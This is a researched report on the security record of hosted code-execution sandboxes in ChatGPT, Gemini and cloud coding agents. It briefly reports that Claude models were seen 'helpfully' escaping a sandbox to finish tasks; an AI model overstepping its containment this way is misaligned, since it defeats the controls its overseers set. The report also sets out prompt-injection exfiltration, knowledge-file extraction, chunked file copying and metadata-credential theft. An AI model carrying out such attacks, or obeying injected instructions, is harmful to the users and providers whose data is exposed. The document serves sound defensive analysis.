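# Security record of hosted code-execution sandboxes in AI assistants and cloud coding agents

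## How hosted code-execution sandboxes work and what they protect

A hosted sandbox is an environment on a provider's computers that runs untrusted code and limits what that code can reach. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use one for their code interpreter, a feature that writes code, runs it and reads the result. Cloud coding agents use one on a remote machine to work on a copy of a whole code repository (a software project's files and history) and propose a change. In both, a language model decides what to run, and usually no person checks the code first. Between 2023 and 2026, security researchers tested how well such sandboxes restricted code at OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and several smaller companies.

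### From a spreadsheet to a chart

Suppose a shop owner uploads a spreadsheet of last year's sales to ChatGPT and asks for monthly totals and a chart. A language model produces likely text, so its totals for four thousand rows might only come close, whereas a short program gets them right. Sean Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, gives this as the reason assistants run code.

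The provider copies the spreadsheet into a sandbox. The model runs on other servers and sends in a few lines of Python. In ChatGPT's version, Park found, a small web server inside the sandbox receives the files and the code, passes the code to a Python process and returns the output, which the model then reads. If the program crashed, for example because a column name had a stray space in it, the model can rewrite it and try again. The finished chart is a file in the sandbox, which the shop owner downloads through a link in the reply. According to *Code Interpreter*, OpenAI's guide for developers, the sandbox expires after twenty minutes without use, and OpenAI discards the data.

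For those minutes the sandbox holds the shop's sales figures. It also holds an operating system, Python packages and the provider's own web server, and the shop owner can ask for code that inspects any of them.

### From a repository to a pull request

A coding task puts more inside the sandbox. Suppose a developer wants an agent to fix a bug in how an app prints dates. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes the steps for the company's agent, Codex. OpenAI prepares a container and clones the repository into it, copying the project from a hosting site such as GitHub. A setup script then installs the software the project needs. This setup phase usually requires internet access because the software comes from public package registries.

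In the agent phase, the model runs terminal commands in a loop to open and edit files, run the tests, read the failures and edit again. By default, OpenAI cuts off internet access before this phase begins. At the end, Codex shows a line-by-line list of its changes, which the developer can turn into a pull request, a formal proposal to merge them into the project's main copy.

Anthropic's competing service, Claude Code on the web, works in nearly the same way. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes a fresh virtual machine for each session. According to the company's help page, the agent pushes its work to a new branch, a parallel line of the code on GitHub, before the developer reviews it.

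Both companies reuse earlier setup work. OpenAI keeps the prepared container for up to twelve hours, and on business plans everyone with access to the environment shares it. Anthropic reuses a snapshot of the disk for roughly seven days. A password that a setup script writes to a file can therefore still be there when the agent starts, and when a colleague's agent starts the next morning.

### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

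A sandbox runs on a machine called the host. Providers rarely give one customer a whole host, because a small program would leave most of its memory unused. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), a paper from Amazon's cloud business, describes the system that runs its customers' short programs. Filling a server with a terabyte of memory can take up to 8,000 of the smallest of these programs. Agache and colleagues therefore require that no program be able to read or infer another's data.

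Much of the danger comes from the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls files, memory and network connections. To open a file, a program sends the kernel a request known as a system call. Kernels are large and have bugs, and a request crafted to exploit one can sometimes give a program powers it should not have. Providers use three main designs to keep sandboxed code away from these bugs or limit the damage.

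A container is a group of processes with its own view of files, network and other processes. The host's kernel creates that separate view and can also block certain system calls. The container still shares this kernel with the host, and code inside the container calls it directly.

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a program of its own between the code and the host. This program does the job of a kernel: when sandboxed code asks for its own process number, for instance, gVisor answers from a private table and the host's kernel never receives the question. The host's kernel remains shared only through the limited set of calls that gVisor makes on its own account, though the processor is shared too.

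A microVM is a small, fast-starting virtual machine with its own kernel. Amazon's version, Firecracker, starts in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MB of memory overhead. Its designers assume that an attacker may take control of the kernel inside. MicroVMs on the same machine still share the physical hardware and the host software that supplies their virtual disks and networks.

The names alone settle little. In gVisor's *Security Model* the developers decline to call their design more or less secure than a virtual machine, because so much depends on what the host exposes to each. Vendors also use the words loosely. OpenAI's developer guide calls its container "a fully sandboxed virtual machine", whereas Park, testing ChatGPT itself, found ordinary Docker containers. (Docker is the most common container software.)

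None of these designs controls what the provider puts inside the sandbox. gVisor's developers write that an attacker who takes over a program in a gVisor sandbox keeps "access to whatever the sandbox is configured to have access to".

### Credentials and network routes

Credentials are the keys and tokens that software uses to prove its identity. They matter because they can give access to resources outside the host, such as a company's stored files.

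Programs on a rented cloud machine often need other cloud services, and developers used to paste long-lived keys into the program to reach them. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered an alternative called a metadata endpoint, an internal address from which a cloud machine reads its settings and collects temporary credentials. The credentials belong to a role, which is a cloud identity with a list of permissions. The role under which sandboxed code acts is called an execution role. It might allow reading a single storage folder or every database in the account. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* explains that a program that collects the credentials gets whatever access the role allows. AWS replaces the credentials automatically, but someone who copies a set can use it from another computer until it expires.

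Only software on the machine can reach the metadata endpoint, and AWS does not require a password there. AWS warns that "potentially any software running on the instance" can view the metadata. This arrangement fails in a hosted sandbox, which runs strangers' code, though it seems reasonable when the machine's owner chose all the software. A provider can block the address from inside the sandbox or attach a role that permits almost nothing. Google blocks it in the Cloud Run sandboxes announced in *Safely run AI-generated code in Cloud Run sandboxes* (Pei and Block, 2026).

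An attacker who steals data inside a sandbox still needs a way to send it out. Network traffic that leaves a sandbox is called egress, and sending data out without permission is called exfiltration. Google's Cloud Run sandboxes block egress unless the developer enables it. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists the theft of code or secrets among the risks of enabling internet access for Codex.

Many tasks need some network access, though, so providers use an allowlist, a list of the destinations a sandbox may contact. For example, a coding sandbox might be allowed to contact only GitHub and one package registry. Providers usually enforce the list with a proxy, a relay outside the sandbox that all traffic passes through. The proxy checks where a request is going, but it may have no information about the request's purpose or whose account will receive the data. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude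 across products* (2026) suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant", because allowing a domain allows everything a visitor can do there, including uploads.

### Four possible attackers

The user exploring their own sandbox is the mildest of the four. The shop owner may ask ChatGPT to list every file it can access, or to run a program unrelated to sales. The provider offers code execution as a feature, so this is a security problem only if the user reaches something that belongs to someone else, such as the provider's credentials, the host or another customer's files.

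Someone who writes a document or repository has no such permission, but can put instructions in a file and wait for someone else to give it to a model. This technique, called prompt injection, hides instructions in material that an AI system reads and then follows. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives the example of a README, the introductory file in a repository, whose odd instructions affect the agent's actions. If the shop owner's spreadsheet came from a supplier and contained such instructions, the resulting Python would run alongside the shop's own figures. The shop owner could legitimately run the same program, but it is an attack when it comes from the supplier, who is using the shop owner's access to reach the shop owner's data.

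The hard part of ordinary hacking is getting code to run on someone else's machine. In *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026), a report on an Amazon product, the security company BeyondTrust argues that a chatbot may remove much of that difficulty because it runs code as part of its normal work. Besides text in a document, BeyondTrust counts a tampered software package as a way in, and Amazon's interpreter included more than 270 third-party packages.

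An injected instruction can do harm without exfiltrating data. Park described a background program that waits in the sandbox for new documents and replaces their links with phishing links. The program could run for hours, until the session ended, and the user would then pass the altered files on to colleagues.

Developers train models to resist such instructions, with some success. Anthropic reports that, on one benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and adapted them to the model's responses. Because persistent attackers sometimes succeed, the sandbox has to contain the model even when it follows an attacker's instructions.

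The builder of a customised assistant has a role between those of user and provider. ChatGPT lets people build assistants, called GPTs, from instructions and reference files and share them with strangers. When visitors upload files to a GPT, a dishonest builder could use its instructions to run code on those files. An honest builder may worry that visitors will use the code interpreter to read the builder's reference files.

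An attacker may also be another customer on the same infrastructure, who can run code in their own sandbox without prompt injection and try to reach other customers' sandboxes. The defence is tenant isolation, which keeps each customer's code and data separate. It can fail in two broad ways. One is a sandbox escape, in which code runs on the host or elsewhere outside the sandbox. The other is a credential inside the sandbox that works for more than one customer, which makes an escape unnecessary. In *Sandbox security*, OpenAI advises developers to give separate environments to users who must not share data.

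A sandbox can also be breached without an attacker. Anthropic's engineers have seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to finish a task. They argue for limits on the environment because a credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, regardless of who or what wrote the code.

### Four questions for any sandbox

Root is the administrator account on a Linux system, and a headline about root access inside an AI company's sandbox sounds alarming. The following example uses two hypothetical sandboxes in which a user has become root.

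The first sandbox contains public software and the user's own spreadsheet. It has no execution role and no network connection, and the provider deletes it after twenty minutes. Code running as root can read every file there, but the files are either freely available or already the user's. It can also wreck the operating system, but the user would lose only one chart. The only remaining concern is the isolation between the sandbox and its host, because root has more ways to probe it than an ordinary account does.

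The second sandbox has the same software and the same isolation from the host, but a setup script has left a token in a file that only root can read. The token gives access to the storage where the provider keeps all its customers' uploads, and the allowlist includes a public file-sharing site. Code running as root can therefore read the token, download the uploads and send them to that site without accessing the host. If a hidden instruction in a spreadsheet triggers this, the user may not notice.

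Sandboxes differ mostly in what generated code can reach. OpenAI says this code "can access the files, credentials, and network available to its environment". For both chat assistants and coding agents, the questions are which files, credentials and network connections the code can reach, and whether it can reach neighbouring workloads.

1. What can code read inside? The user's own files and public packages matter little. Private source code, another person's uploads and the provider's internal programs matter more. Google's Cloud Run sandboxes, for example, let code read the files of the service around them, so a password that a developer had saved there would be in view.

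2. Which credentials are within reach? They may sit in a file, in a program's settings or behind a metadata endpoint, and the damage depends on what each one opens and for how long. Some providers keep the valuable ones outside. Claude Code's virtual machine holds only a restricted credential for GitHub, which a proxy exchanges for the developer's real token after the request has left.

3. How can data leave? Open internet access is the obvious route, but a setting that turns it off may not close every other one. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web* warns that the agent can still contact Anthropic's own servers with network access disabled, and that data may get out that way. Even the lookups that turn domain names into network addresses can carry data, a trick known as DNS tunnelling.

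4. Are other customers exposed? A researcher who reads one sandbox from top to bottom has not shown this. It takes a shared container, a route to the host or a credential that opens other people's data, and a demonstration that the route works.

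## ChatGPT's Code Interpreter: readable files and a container shared between GPTs

By May 2023 OpenAI had given some ChatGPT users a code interpreter, and one of them spent about twenty hours looking for its limits. The user's post on the forum LessWrong, *Jailbreaking GPT-4′s code interpreter*, begins with six rules that the model gave when asked about its restrictions. The model said that code could read, write and delete files only in certain folders, could not run system commands, had to stay within resource limits and kept nothing between conversations. The user got past all six rules. Code could read nearly any file on the system, including those in a folder labelled "internal" that held the program for handling web requests. It could also write more than 80 GB to disk within minutes and open a file saved in an earlier conversation.

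GPT-4 may have invented some of the rules. Commenters pointed out that it is not a reliable source on its own configuration, and the post's author expected at least a third of the rules to be made up. But the files were real, and they included a README that OpenAI had left for anyone who came looking. In it, OpenAI explained that each user gets a sandboxed system, so "it's expected that you can see and modify files on this system".

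People kept rediscovering this. *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system*, another user's tour, describes the same README on a machine with two processors, 1 GB of memory and apparently eight exabytes of disk, which the user did not believe. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Hijacked the OpenAI Assistant Code Interpreter Successfully?*, a user announced a break-in after asking for a list of files, and another member suggested reading the README.

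### OpenAI's stated boundary

An OpenAI engineer who had helped build the feature replied to the LessWrong post that users had misunderstood where the intended boundaries lay: "They're not inside the Python interpreter, and they're not in the model." According to the engineer, nothing in the sandbox was private, including the code OpenAI used to run the service. The rules about folders were meant to discourage the model from damaging its own machine. Other limits, such as the sandbox's lack of internet access, protected other people.

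This is a reasonable place to draw the line, because a user who is allowed to run any Python program can read whatever that program can read, and a model asked to prevent this would have to predict what every program does. Drawing the line there also means that the tours revealed little about the outer boundary, except that one user failed to connect to the internet.

OpenAI pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for a security flaw, and its bounty rules take the same position as the engineer. They exclude code execution inside the Python sandbox as "an intended product feature". Anyone who believes they have run code outside the sandbox must submit the system's description of its kernel. Inside the sandbox, that description shows a Linux version dated January 2016, and every running program belongs to an account called "sandbox". In *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty*, the developer Willison called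 this passage of the rules significantly more useful than the official documentation.

The old kernel version is more likely a result of gVisor than a flaw in itself, because gVisor stands in for the host's kernel and can report whatever version its developers choose. The bounty rules do not specify the sandbox's design, but *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes an earlier gVisor sandbox where OpenAI tested programs that its models had written.

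The kernel check can reveal an escape, but not other failures of isolation. A researcher who found another user's files inside a properly working container would still see the 2016 kernel.

OpenAI has since allowed ChatGPT to do more inside the sandbox. In January 2026 Willison found it running Bash, the standard Linux command language, and installing packages. In 2023 the model often produced replies claiming that it could not run any system commands.

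### One container for all of a user's GPTs

In the reply, the engineer said that OpenAI gave each user a single sandbox, so two conversations open at the same time could see the same files. The engineer called this "a bit surprising (though it has no security impact)". That was nearly right in May 2023, because both conversations belonged to the same person and mostly followed that person's instructions. In November, OpenAI introduced GPTs, and some of a user's conversations began to follow instructions written by strangers.

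The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported the consequence to OpenAI that same month. His Embrace The Red blog post *ChatGPT* describes a short test. He put a file into an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, then opened a public GPT and had it list the files it could access. The list included his file, the machine had the same name, and the GPT could both read and overwrite the file. Someone who analysed bank statements in ChatGPT and then tried a stranger's travel-planning GPT would have given that GPT, which follows the stranger's instructions, access to the statements.

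Builders were exposed too, because OpenAI's system copied a GPT's knowledge files (the reference documents its builder had uploaded) into the same space as soon as the GPT used the code interpreter. Other GPTs opened by that user could then read them. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) reports that the last of several GPTs opened in a row could likewise list the files of all the others. In a test in *A New Era in LLM Security* (2024), a user deleted a conversation, started a new one, and could still read a file from the deleted conversation.

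A thief would also need a way to get the files out. OpenAI blocked the sandbox's internet access (although it had to close a leak through DNS lookups in February 2026), but ChatGPT had other tools that could reach the web. In late 2023, Avram Piltch reproduced another of Rehberger's findings in the Tom's Hardware article *ChatGPT's New Code Interpreter Has Giant Security Hole*. He uploaded a file containing a made-up password and gave ChatGPT the address of a web page on which he had put a weather forecast and some instructions. ChatGPT summarised the forecast, but it also read the file, added the contents to a web address on Piltch's server and loaded that address. The network block didn't prevent this because the request came from ChatGPT's browsing tool, not the sandbox.

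In his post on the shared container, Rehberger demonstrates the reading and overwriting but not this last step. OpenAI still confirmed that the sharing was a security problem. He writes that it then didn't answer his follow-up questions, and he published after more than 90 days. By then OpenAI had switched the code interpreter off by default in new GPTs. It fixed the flaw in May 2024, about six months after his report.

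Rehberger had recommended a separate container for every GPT session. This works because code in one container cannot open a file that exists only in another, regardless of the GPT's instructions. Park, the Trend Micro researcher, later found that ChatGPT launched a container when a conversation needed one, which is consistent with Rehberger's recommendation.

### Knowledge files that visitors could download

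Separate containers do not protect a builder's files from visitors to the builder's own GPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI's custom ChatGPTs might let users download your uploaded knowledge files* (2023), published the week GPTs appeared, reported that visitors could often get a GPT's files by asking for them. The salary site Levels.fyi had exposed a spreadsheet of technology-industry pay this way. Within four days, OpenAI had added a warning to the upload page that files can be downloaded when the code interpreter is on.

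A year later, Marco Figueroa, who manages Mozilla's generative AI bug bounty programme, 0din, reached the same point in more steps. *Prompt Injecting Your Way To Shell* (Figueroa, 2024) describes how he started with a stray error message about a missing directory, then browsed the sandbox's internal folder, ran and moved files, and retrieved the instructions and knowledge files of 0din's own GPT. He hoped to claim the $20,000 until he read the exclusion.

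According to Dark Reading's *ChatGPT Exposes Its Instructions, Knowledge & OS Files*, OpenAI did not consider any of this a vulnerability, alleged "technical inaccuracies" in the research, and pointed to its warnings to builders. Figueroa called it "a pure design flaw" and argued that organisations had uploaded confidential data without understanding who could access it.

Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When GPT Spills the Tea*, measured how often such retrieval worked on 450 randomly chosen GPTs with knowledge files. They obtained original files from 284 of the 296 GPTs with the code interpreter on (95.95%) and from none of the 154 with it off. From this they estimated that nearly 80,000 GPTs were at risk. Of 566 PDFs they obtained, 163 carried explicit copyright notices, and the files included commercial textbooks and internal documents from a listed company.

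They also found that OpenAI had tried to prevent these downloads. A builder could download a knowledge file from a link, but a visitor who followed the same kind of link got an error. This restriction covered only the stored file. Code in the sandbox had to be able to read that file for the GPT to use it, so the code could also copy the contents into a new file, which visitors were allowed to download.

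OpenAI's answer to Dark Reading is hard to reconcile with this control, because there was no reason to block downloads by visitors if they were expected behaviour. The company had not always treated leaks from GPTs as normal, either. InfoQ (2024) reported that OpenAI had patched flaws through which the security firm Adversa AI obtained GPTs' prompts and documents. OpenAI also acknowledged Shen and colleagues' report.

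Builders can turn off the code interpreter, which stopped every download of an original file in the study, but the files' contents can still leak. ChatGPT's search tool for knowledge files sent the full text of 55.3% of the files tested to the visitor's client, where anyone inspecting the traffic could read it. In July 2026, a user in the forum thread *Is it expected that users can open Knowledge Base JSON files* was still advising a worried builder to treat everything in a GPT as public.

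### What could persist within a session

Park's Trend Micro study, *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities*, is about a different victim, a user who uploads a document, or has ChatGPT read one, without knowing that someone has tampered with it. Park assumes that an attacker wants the user's files and has little interest in the code and data supplied with the sandbox.

In June 2024 Park uploaded a spreadsheet with a hyperlink in one cell, and ChatGPT showed only a generic error. In Park's reconstruction, the Python process failed to parse the link, and the sandbox's small web server passed on the failure in a form that OpenAI's outer server could not interpret. If this is right, a bad file inside the sandbox could disrupt software outside it. By December the same file produced a proper explanation, so Park concluded that OpenAI had patched the fault. Park warns that crafted files of this kind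 might lead to data theft, though the test produced nothing worse than an error message.

Park gave a fuller demonstration of the background program that swaps links in documents, running it on a Word file that came back with a test address behind its link. This worked because code in the sandbox could start a program that kept running after ChatGPT finished its reply, with the same access to the upload folder as the user's own code. OpenAI's system stopped the program and reset the sandbox when the session ended, but documents the user had already downloaded stayed altered and could harm people who had never used ChatGPT.

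Park also described but did not demonstrate an attack in which someone replaces a Python module, a library file, that the sandbox's web server loads. The server would then run the attacker's code and could send altered messages to OpenAI's other systems. The user's code ran under an ordinary account, and only root had access to the server's own folder, so an attacker would have needed to find a module that the ordinary account could change. Microsoft 365 Copilot's sandbox later turned out to have a similar layout.

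Park's recommendations include limits on background processes, stricter file permissions and checks on incoming and outgoing messages. These measures would not depend on the model detecting a problem.

### Refusals and the CIRCLE benchmark

A model's refusal to run suspicious code protects little when users are exploring their own sandboxes. It can help against injected instructions, since the sandbox cannot tell an attacker's Python from the user's, but models refuse inconsistently. Piltch repeated his test over several days and found that ChatGPT sometimes sent the data, sometimes declined, and sometimes produced a link for him to click. In some chats it would not open the web page, but it then opened the page in a new chat.

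Builders who told their GPTs to keep files private had similar results. In Shen and colleagues' survey, six of the twelve GPTs that withstood the download attack did so because of such instructions. The researchers then tried three of these instructions on test GPTs. One protected every file when it was the GPT's only instruction, but none once they added a description of the GPT's job. The most explicit, which forbade downloading and copying, protected every file in three of four set-ups, but in the other a quarter of the files could be downloaded.

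Chua (2025), in *Running in CIRCLE?*, measured refusals across hosted interpreters for one kind of misuse, programs that use up a machine's processor time, memory or disk. Chua, who works for Singapore's Government Technology Agency, wrote 60 direct requests with help from an OpenAI model, 20 for each resource. Another 60 tasks were each paired with 20 cover stories, such as a need to tune a company's servers, to make 1,200 indirect requests. Chua sent all 1,260 requests to seven OpenAI and Google models with their providers' interpreters switched on. GPT-4.1 sorted the results into six categories, three of which appear here.

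| Model | Refused | Completed the task | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.5% | 43.7% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.0% | 40.5% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.6% | 38.2% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.6% | 16.4% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 4.0% | 20.3% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 4.8% | 19.8% | 65.1% |
| o4-mini | 7.1% | 70.2% | 12.2% |

The remaining responses were faulty code, questions to the user or offers of a safer alternative. OpenAI's o4-mini refused most often but also completed the most tasks, so a model's refusal rate was a poor predictor of how much of its code would run.

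In these results, a completed task does not mean that the provider's machine was harmed. Chua kept the tasks within the interpreters' usual limits, with memory use of no more than 1 or 2 GB. Many of them resemble ordinary engineering work, so running them may well be the right response. The timeouts are more informative, because a time limit stops a runaway program even when the model has not detected a problem. Google documented a 30-second limit on each run, and Chua thinks this partly explains why the Gemini models timed out so often.

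Chua also concludes that cover stories weaken the models' defences, but the evidence is mixed. Gemini 2.0 Flash completed 25.0% of the direct requests and 16.0% of the indirect ones, although the indirect ones timed out far more often. GPT-4.1 was both the judge and one of the models tested, and *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of such benchmarks, notes that Chua reports no measure of agreement between raters. All seven models are well behind current ones, so the exact rates are out of date.

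An attack can succeed even when the model's reply looks like a safe refusal, so Ba, Li and Li (2026), in *CIBER*, inspected the machine after each attack. They tested six models in two open-source interpreters. Attacks that described harmful code in words succeeded 62.5% of the time, compared with 48.4% for attacks that included the code itself, which suggests that models react partly to whether a prompt looks like an attack. These rates do not carry over to ChatGPT, because Ba and colleagues ran the interpreters on their own machines.

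Refusals reduce the number of successful attacks but don't limit what a successful one can do. OpenAI now pays for some findings of this kind through a separate safety bounty, which OpenAI (2026) announced in March. It covers text that hijacks a victim's agent and leaks the victim's data, provided the attack works at least half the time. An attack that worked one time in three would not qualify, though a patient attacker could still use it.

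### Whose data the reports exposed

The early tours and Figueroa's work on the internal folder showed users the sandbox that OpenAI had assigned to them. They found system files, hardware details and web server source code that OpenAI did not regard as secret. *Opening A Pandora's Box* (2024) classifies exposure of such host information as a vulnerability. But none of these reports describes a working credential for OpenAI's own systems, and without one the information mainly helps someone already planning to escape the sandbox.

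The shared container put other people's data at risk, since a GPT's builder could reach a visitor's files and one builder's documents could become readable through another's GPT. The knowledge-file downloads exposed builders' files to visitors, and Piltch's web page extracted a user's upload through the browser. Park's background program disclosed nothing, but it belongs with these cases because it altered a victim's documents.

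Figueroa shared a chat and found that a second account could open a file stored in the chat's sandbox. This is harder to classify than his other observations, because the owner had chosen to share the conversation but might not have expected to share the file too.

In each case, the product or the victim had already connected the two parties, by opening a GPT, reading a page or sharing a chat. Nobody reported reading the files of an unconnected customer. Rehberger found that each user had an isolated container, but the GPTs inside it were not isolated from one another. The 2023 LessWrong post reported no case of two users on the same machine.

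## Google Gemini's Python sandbox: internal data inside a sandbox that held

Gemini, Google's chat assistant, also runs Python in a hosted sandbox, and Google's security staff reviewed its contents before launch. In 2024 two invited researchers, Roni Carta and Justin Gardner, still found confidential internal files there. They did not escape from the sandbox or reach any user's data. *We hacked Google’s A.I Gemini and leaked its source code* (Carta, 2025) describes how they found the files and how the files got there.

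### A search inside the sandbox

The two were at bugSWAT, a Las Vegas event where outside researchers attack Google's AI products with help from the company's security team. It was their second visit. *We Hacked Google A.I. for $50,000* (Carta, 2024) recounts the 2023 event, where they worked with a third researcher, Joseph Thacker.

Google gave the researchers early access to an upcoming version of Gemini, with documentation of its new features. When they asked for a simple Python program, Gemini wrote one and offered a button to run it in the sandbox. They could replace the program with their own before it ran, which let them run suspicious code that the model might have refused to write.

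The sandbox used gVisor, Google's substitute for the host's kernel. Google's bounty rules in early 2025 listed sandbox escapes among the flaws that give direct access to its servers, with rewards of $101,010 for an escape in the most sensitive products and $75,000 in ordinary ones. Carta puts the reward for escaping Gemini's sandbox at $100,000 and had seen no sign that anyone had earned it.

A member of Google's security team suggested looking instead for data inside the sandbox that should not have been there. This problem is separate from escape, and gVisor does not try to solve it. According to gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting*, the software's main purpose is to stop code from "getting out of the box". Its developers generally do not treat reading files within one sandbox as critical, and by default they do not assign such a flaw a CVE number. They ask researchers to report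 a service's configuration mistakes to its operator.

Johann Rehberger, who reported ChatGPT's shared container, explored this sandbox when Google still called the assistant Bard. Embrace The Red's *Exploring Google Bard's Data Visualization Feature (Code Interpreter)* describes how he listed its files. Bard often failed to show printed text, so he had it draw the file names on a chart. He found no data from earlier sessions and nothing he considered sensitive. His list includes the program file that Carta and Gardner later took apart, but he does not report opening it.

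### Copying a 579 MB file through printed text

Carta and Gardner could not open a command line because the sandbox ran only a custom version of Python. That version still included Python's usual file tools, which they used to list the file system. One program file stood out at 579 MB.

They first tried to print the whole file as text, but this froze the sandbox until it timed out. They then tried to send the file out over the network, but every attempt failed, including DNS lookups. Printing about 10 MB at a time worked, so they automated the requests and rejoined the pieces on their own computer. This took several hours.

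The network block did not prevent this because printed output takes a different route. Google's servers collect the output and display it in the user's browser, which they must do for a code interpreter to be useful. A program that can print a sales total can also print any file it can read, since any file can be written out as text. Google could limit the amount of text, but the user could then ask for the file in smaller pieces. Google could also scan the output for confidential material, but code can disguise the text before printing it. Keeping the file out of the sandbox is more reliable.

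The network block still helps against prompt injection. If instructions in a supplier's spreadsheet cause Gemini to run a program, the output goes to the person who uploaded the spreadsheet. It could reach the supplier only if the sandbox had a network connection or Gemini had another tool that could reach the web.

### Approved source code and unapproved definitions

The program file contained many smaller files, including Python source code from google3, Google's internal code repository. Some of this code handled Gemini's requests to services such as YouTube, Google Flights and Google Maps. One script included a string for detecting attempts to print it, so the researchers thought they had found something secret.

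Google's security team had approved this code for public exposure well before launch but had left the detection string in place. The code ran the sandbox and its tools, although Carta's title might have led readers to expect the language model itself.

The next day, in a hotel suite with Google's security staff, they found material that the team had not meant to release. It included protocol buffer definitions, which are files that list the fields in the messages Google's programs exchange. Some of the definitions in the program file set out the categories that Google uses to classify user data. Carta also lists sixteen files of security definitions, which cover areas such as credentials, permissions and identities.

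The forms were blank, so they contained no user data. A credential definition shows which fields a credential has, but it doesn't grant access to anything. Carta does not report finding a working password, key or token in the sandbox.

Google traced the definitions to its build system, the software that turns source code into finished programs. An automated step adds security definitions to any program that seems to need them to enforce internal rules. It added them to the sandbox's program, which did not need them. Carta does not say at what stage the security team did its review, but a review of the source files alone would have missed anything a later step added.

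A Google engineer who works on the sandbox explained in an online discussion of the post that Google starts new sandboxes from a saved copy of a running one. Each new sandbox gets a private layer for its own changes, which is consistent with Rehberger's finding that no files remained from earlier sessions. But the files under that layer are shared, so a confidential file in the saved copy would be readable in every sandbox made from it.

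Carta gives Google's explanation of the cause but does not describe the repair. Turning off the unnecessary step for this program would remove these definitions, and inspecting the finished program before release would catch other unexpected additions. Google named the pair the event's Most Valuable Hackers. Google later removed the button for running code, but the engineer said this was because few people used it. Gemini kept using the sandbox for data analysis and for its connections to other services.

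### Whether this was a hack

Some programmers in the same discussion were unimpressed. One wrote that using a standard tool to pull a few file names out of a program was hardly hacking. Another thought that the sandbox had worked and that nothing sensitive had left it. The Google engineer found the post's title "a bit sensationalized".

They have a point about the severity, since the researchers reached no user data and no other machine. But the simplicity of the last step does little to show that nothing leaked. Others replied that the security team had approved the sandbox's contents without noticing what the build system had added. That was a mistake however easy it was to find, and if anything an easy extraction makes it worse, because more people could have done it.

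It is less clear how much the secrecy of the definitions mattered. Commenters argued that they were already in a public collection of Google's internal definitions, which another researcher had posted years earlier. Google nevertheless treats such files as highly confidential, according to Carta, and they can help an attacker. brutecat's *StubZero* (2026) describes a flaw in a Google Cloud service that returned the definition of any message in google3. brutecat calls this "a gold mine", because the definitions show what Google's systems expect in a request and what they return. Using the older public collection as a reference, brutecat and a second researcher went on to run code in Google Cloud's production systems, for which Google paid $148,337.

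For that attack, brutecat needed both the definitions and separate flaws that let an outsider create and run internal tasks. A leak like the one from Gemini's sandbox would save such an attacker some guesswork but would not give them access to anything.

### Sandboxes with different access to Google's services

Carta and Gardner could not at first explain how Gemini's Python code looked up flights when its network access was blocked. They found the explanation in the source code. A program in the sandbox writes its request to a local channel that is already open when the program starts. Software outside the sandbox reads the request, contacts Google Flights and writes the result back, so the program needs no network connection of its own.

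Using the definitions from the program file, the researchers wrote valid requests and called some of these services directly. They then noticed that not every sandbox offered the same services. Software outside the sandbox listened for requests to Google's services if Gemini had started the sandbox while working on a task. If a user had started it with the button, the channels were present but nothing was listening for those requests.

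Gemini starts a sandbox when its plan for answering a question involves code. If a user asks for the earliest flight from Toronto to New York, it might plan to search Google Flights and sort the results by date, then write a program to do this and run it in a sandbox with access to the flight service. Carta and Gardner wondered whether they could use prompt injection to influence the plan, so that Gemini would run their code in its own, better-connected sandbox.

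With help from Google's security team, they occasionally reached what appeared to be such a sandbox. Success depended partly on chance because a language model's output is somewhat random, so the same prompt can lead to a different plan each time. Carta does not say how often the attempt worked.

They hoped this would lead to something much more serious. In the internal code they had noticed a message handler (software that responds to one type of request) that looked as though it might read files on Google's internal infrastructure. If code in the better-connected sandbox could call this handler, a user might be able to read Google's own files. Carta expected Google to give such a flaw its highest priority.

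Carta and Gardner had seen evidence that the handler existed, but they could not reproduce the attack consistently enough to find out whether the sandbox could reach it. Google's security team investigated and concluded that the handler was not available through the request system that the sandbox used, and that only callers elsewhere could reach it. This conclusion rests on Google's own review, since the researchers never tested the route themselves.

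An attacker might still want to misuse the ordinary services, which remained available. Google's defence is to treat everything in the sandbox as untrusted and filter each request outside it. Code that an attacker has slipped into Gemini's plan could request a flight search, as Gemini can, but could not switch off the filter.

Carta argues that running code would still give an attacker some advantages. An attacker using only text has to manipulate the model at every step, whereas a program can call several services in a fixed order with exact settings. The program might also change a service's response before it reaches Gemini, which would then have little basis for rejecting a false price that seemed to come from Google Flights. Both attacks are plausible, especially the second, but the researchers did not demonstrate either.

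### Later tests of Google's systems

Later research has added little about what Gemini's sandbox contains or how well it prevents escapes. Chua used Google's interpreter only to test how Gemini models handled resource-intensive requests, and Ba and colleagues did not test it. The most detailed public account of the sandbox's contents still comes from the 2024 event, and Google may have changed the sandbox considerably since then.

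Research on another Google product suggests how much worse the Gemini findings could have been if the sandbox had held a powerful credential. Companies use Vertex AI Agent Engine to run AI agents they have built. *Double Agents* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an agent that the team built to request credentials from its machine's metadata endpoint. The agent received the credentials of an identity that Google manages and attaches to such agents by default.

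With these credentials, the team could read everything in the cloud storage of the project that deployed the agent, which for a company using the service would be its own project. The team could also download private Google container images, the packaged software that Agent Engine runs on, and see the names of others it had not known about. These credentials gave access to storage on other machines, whereas Carta and Gardner could copy only what Google had built into the sandbox.

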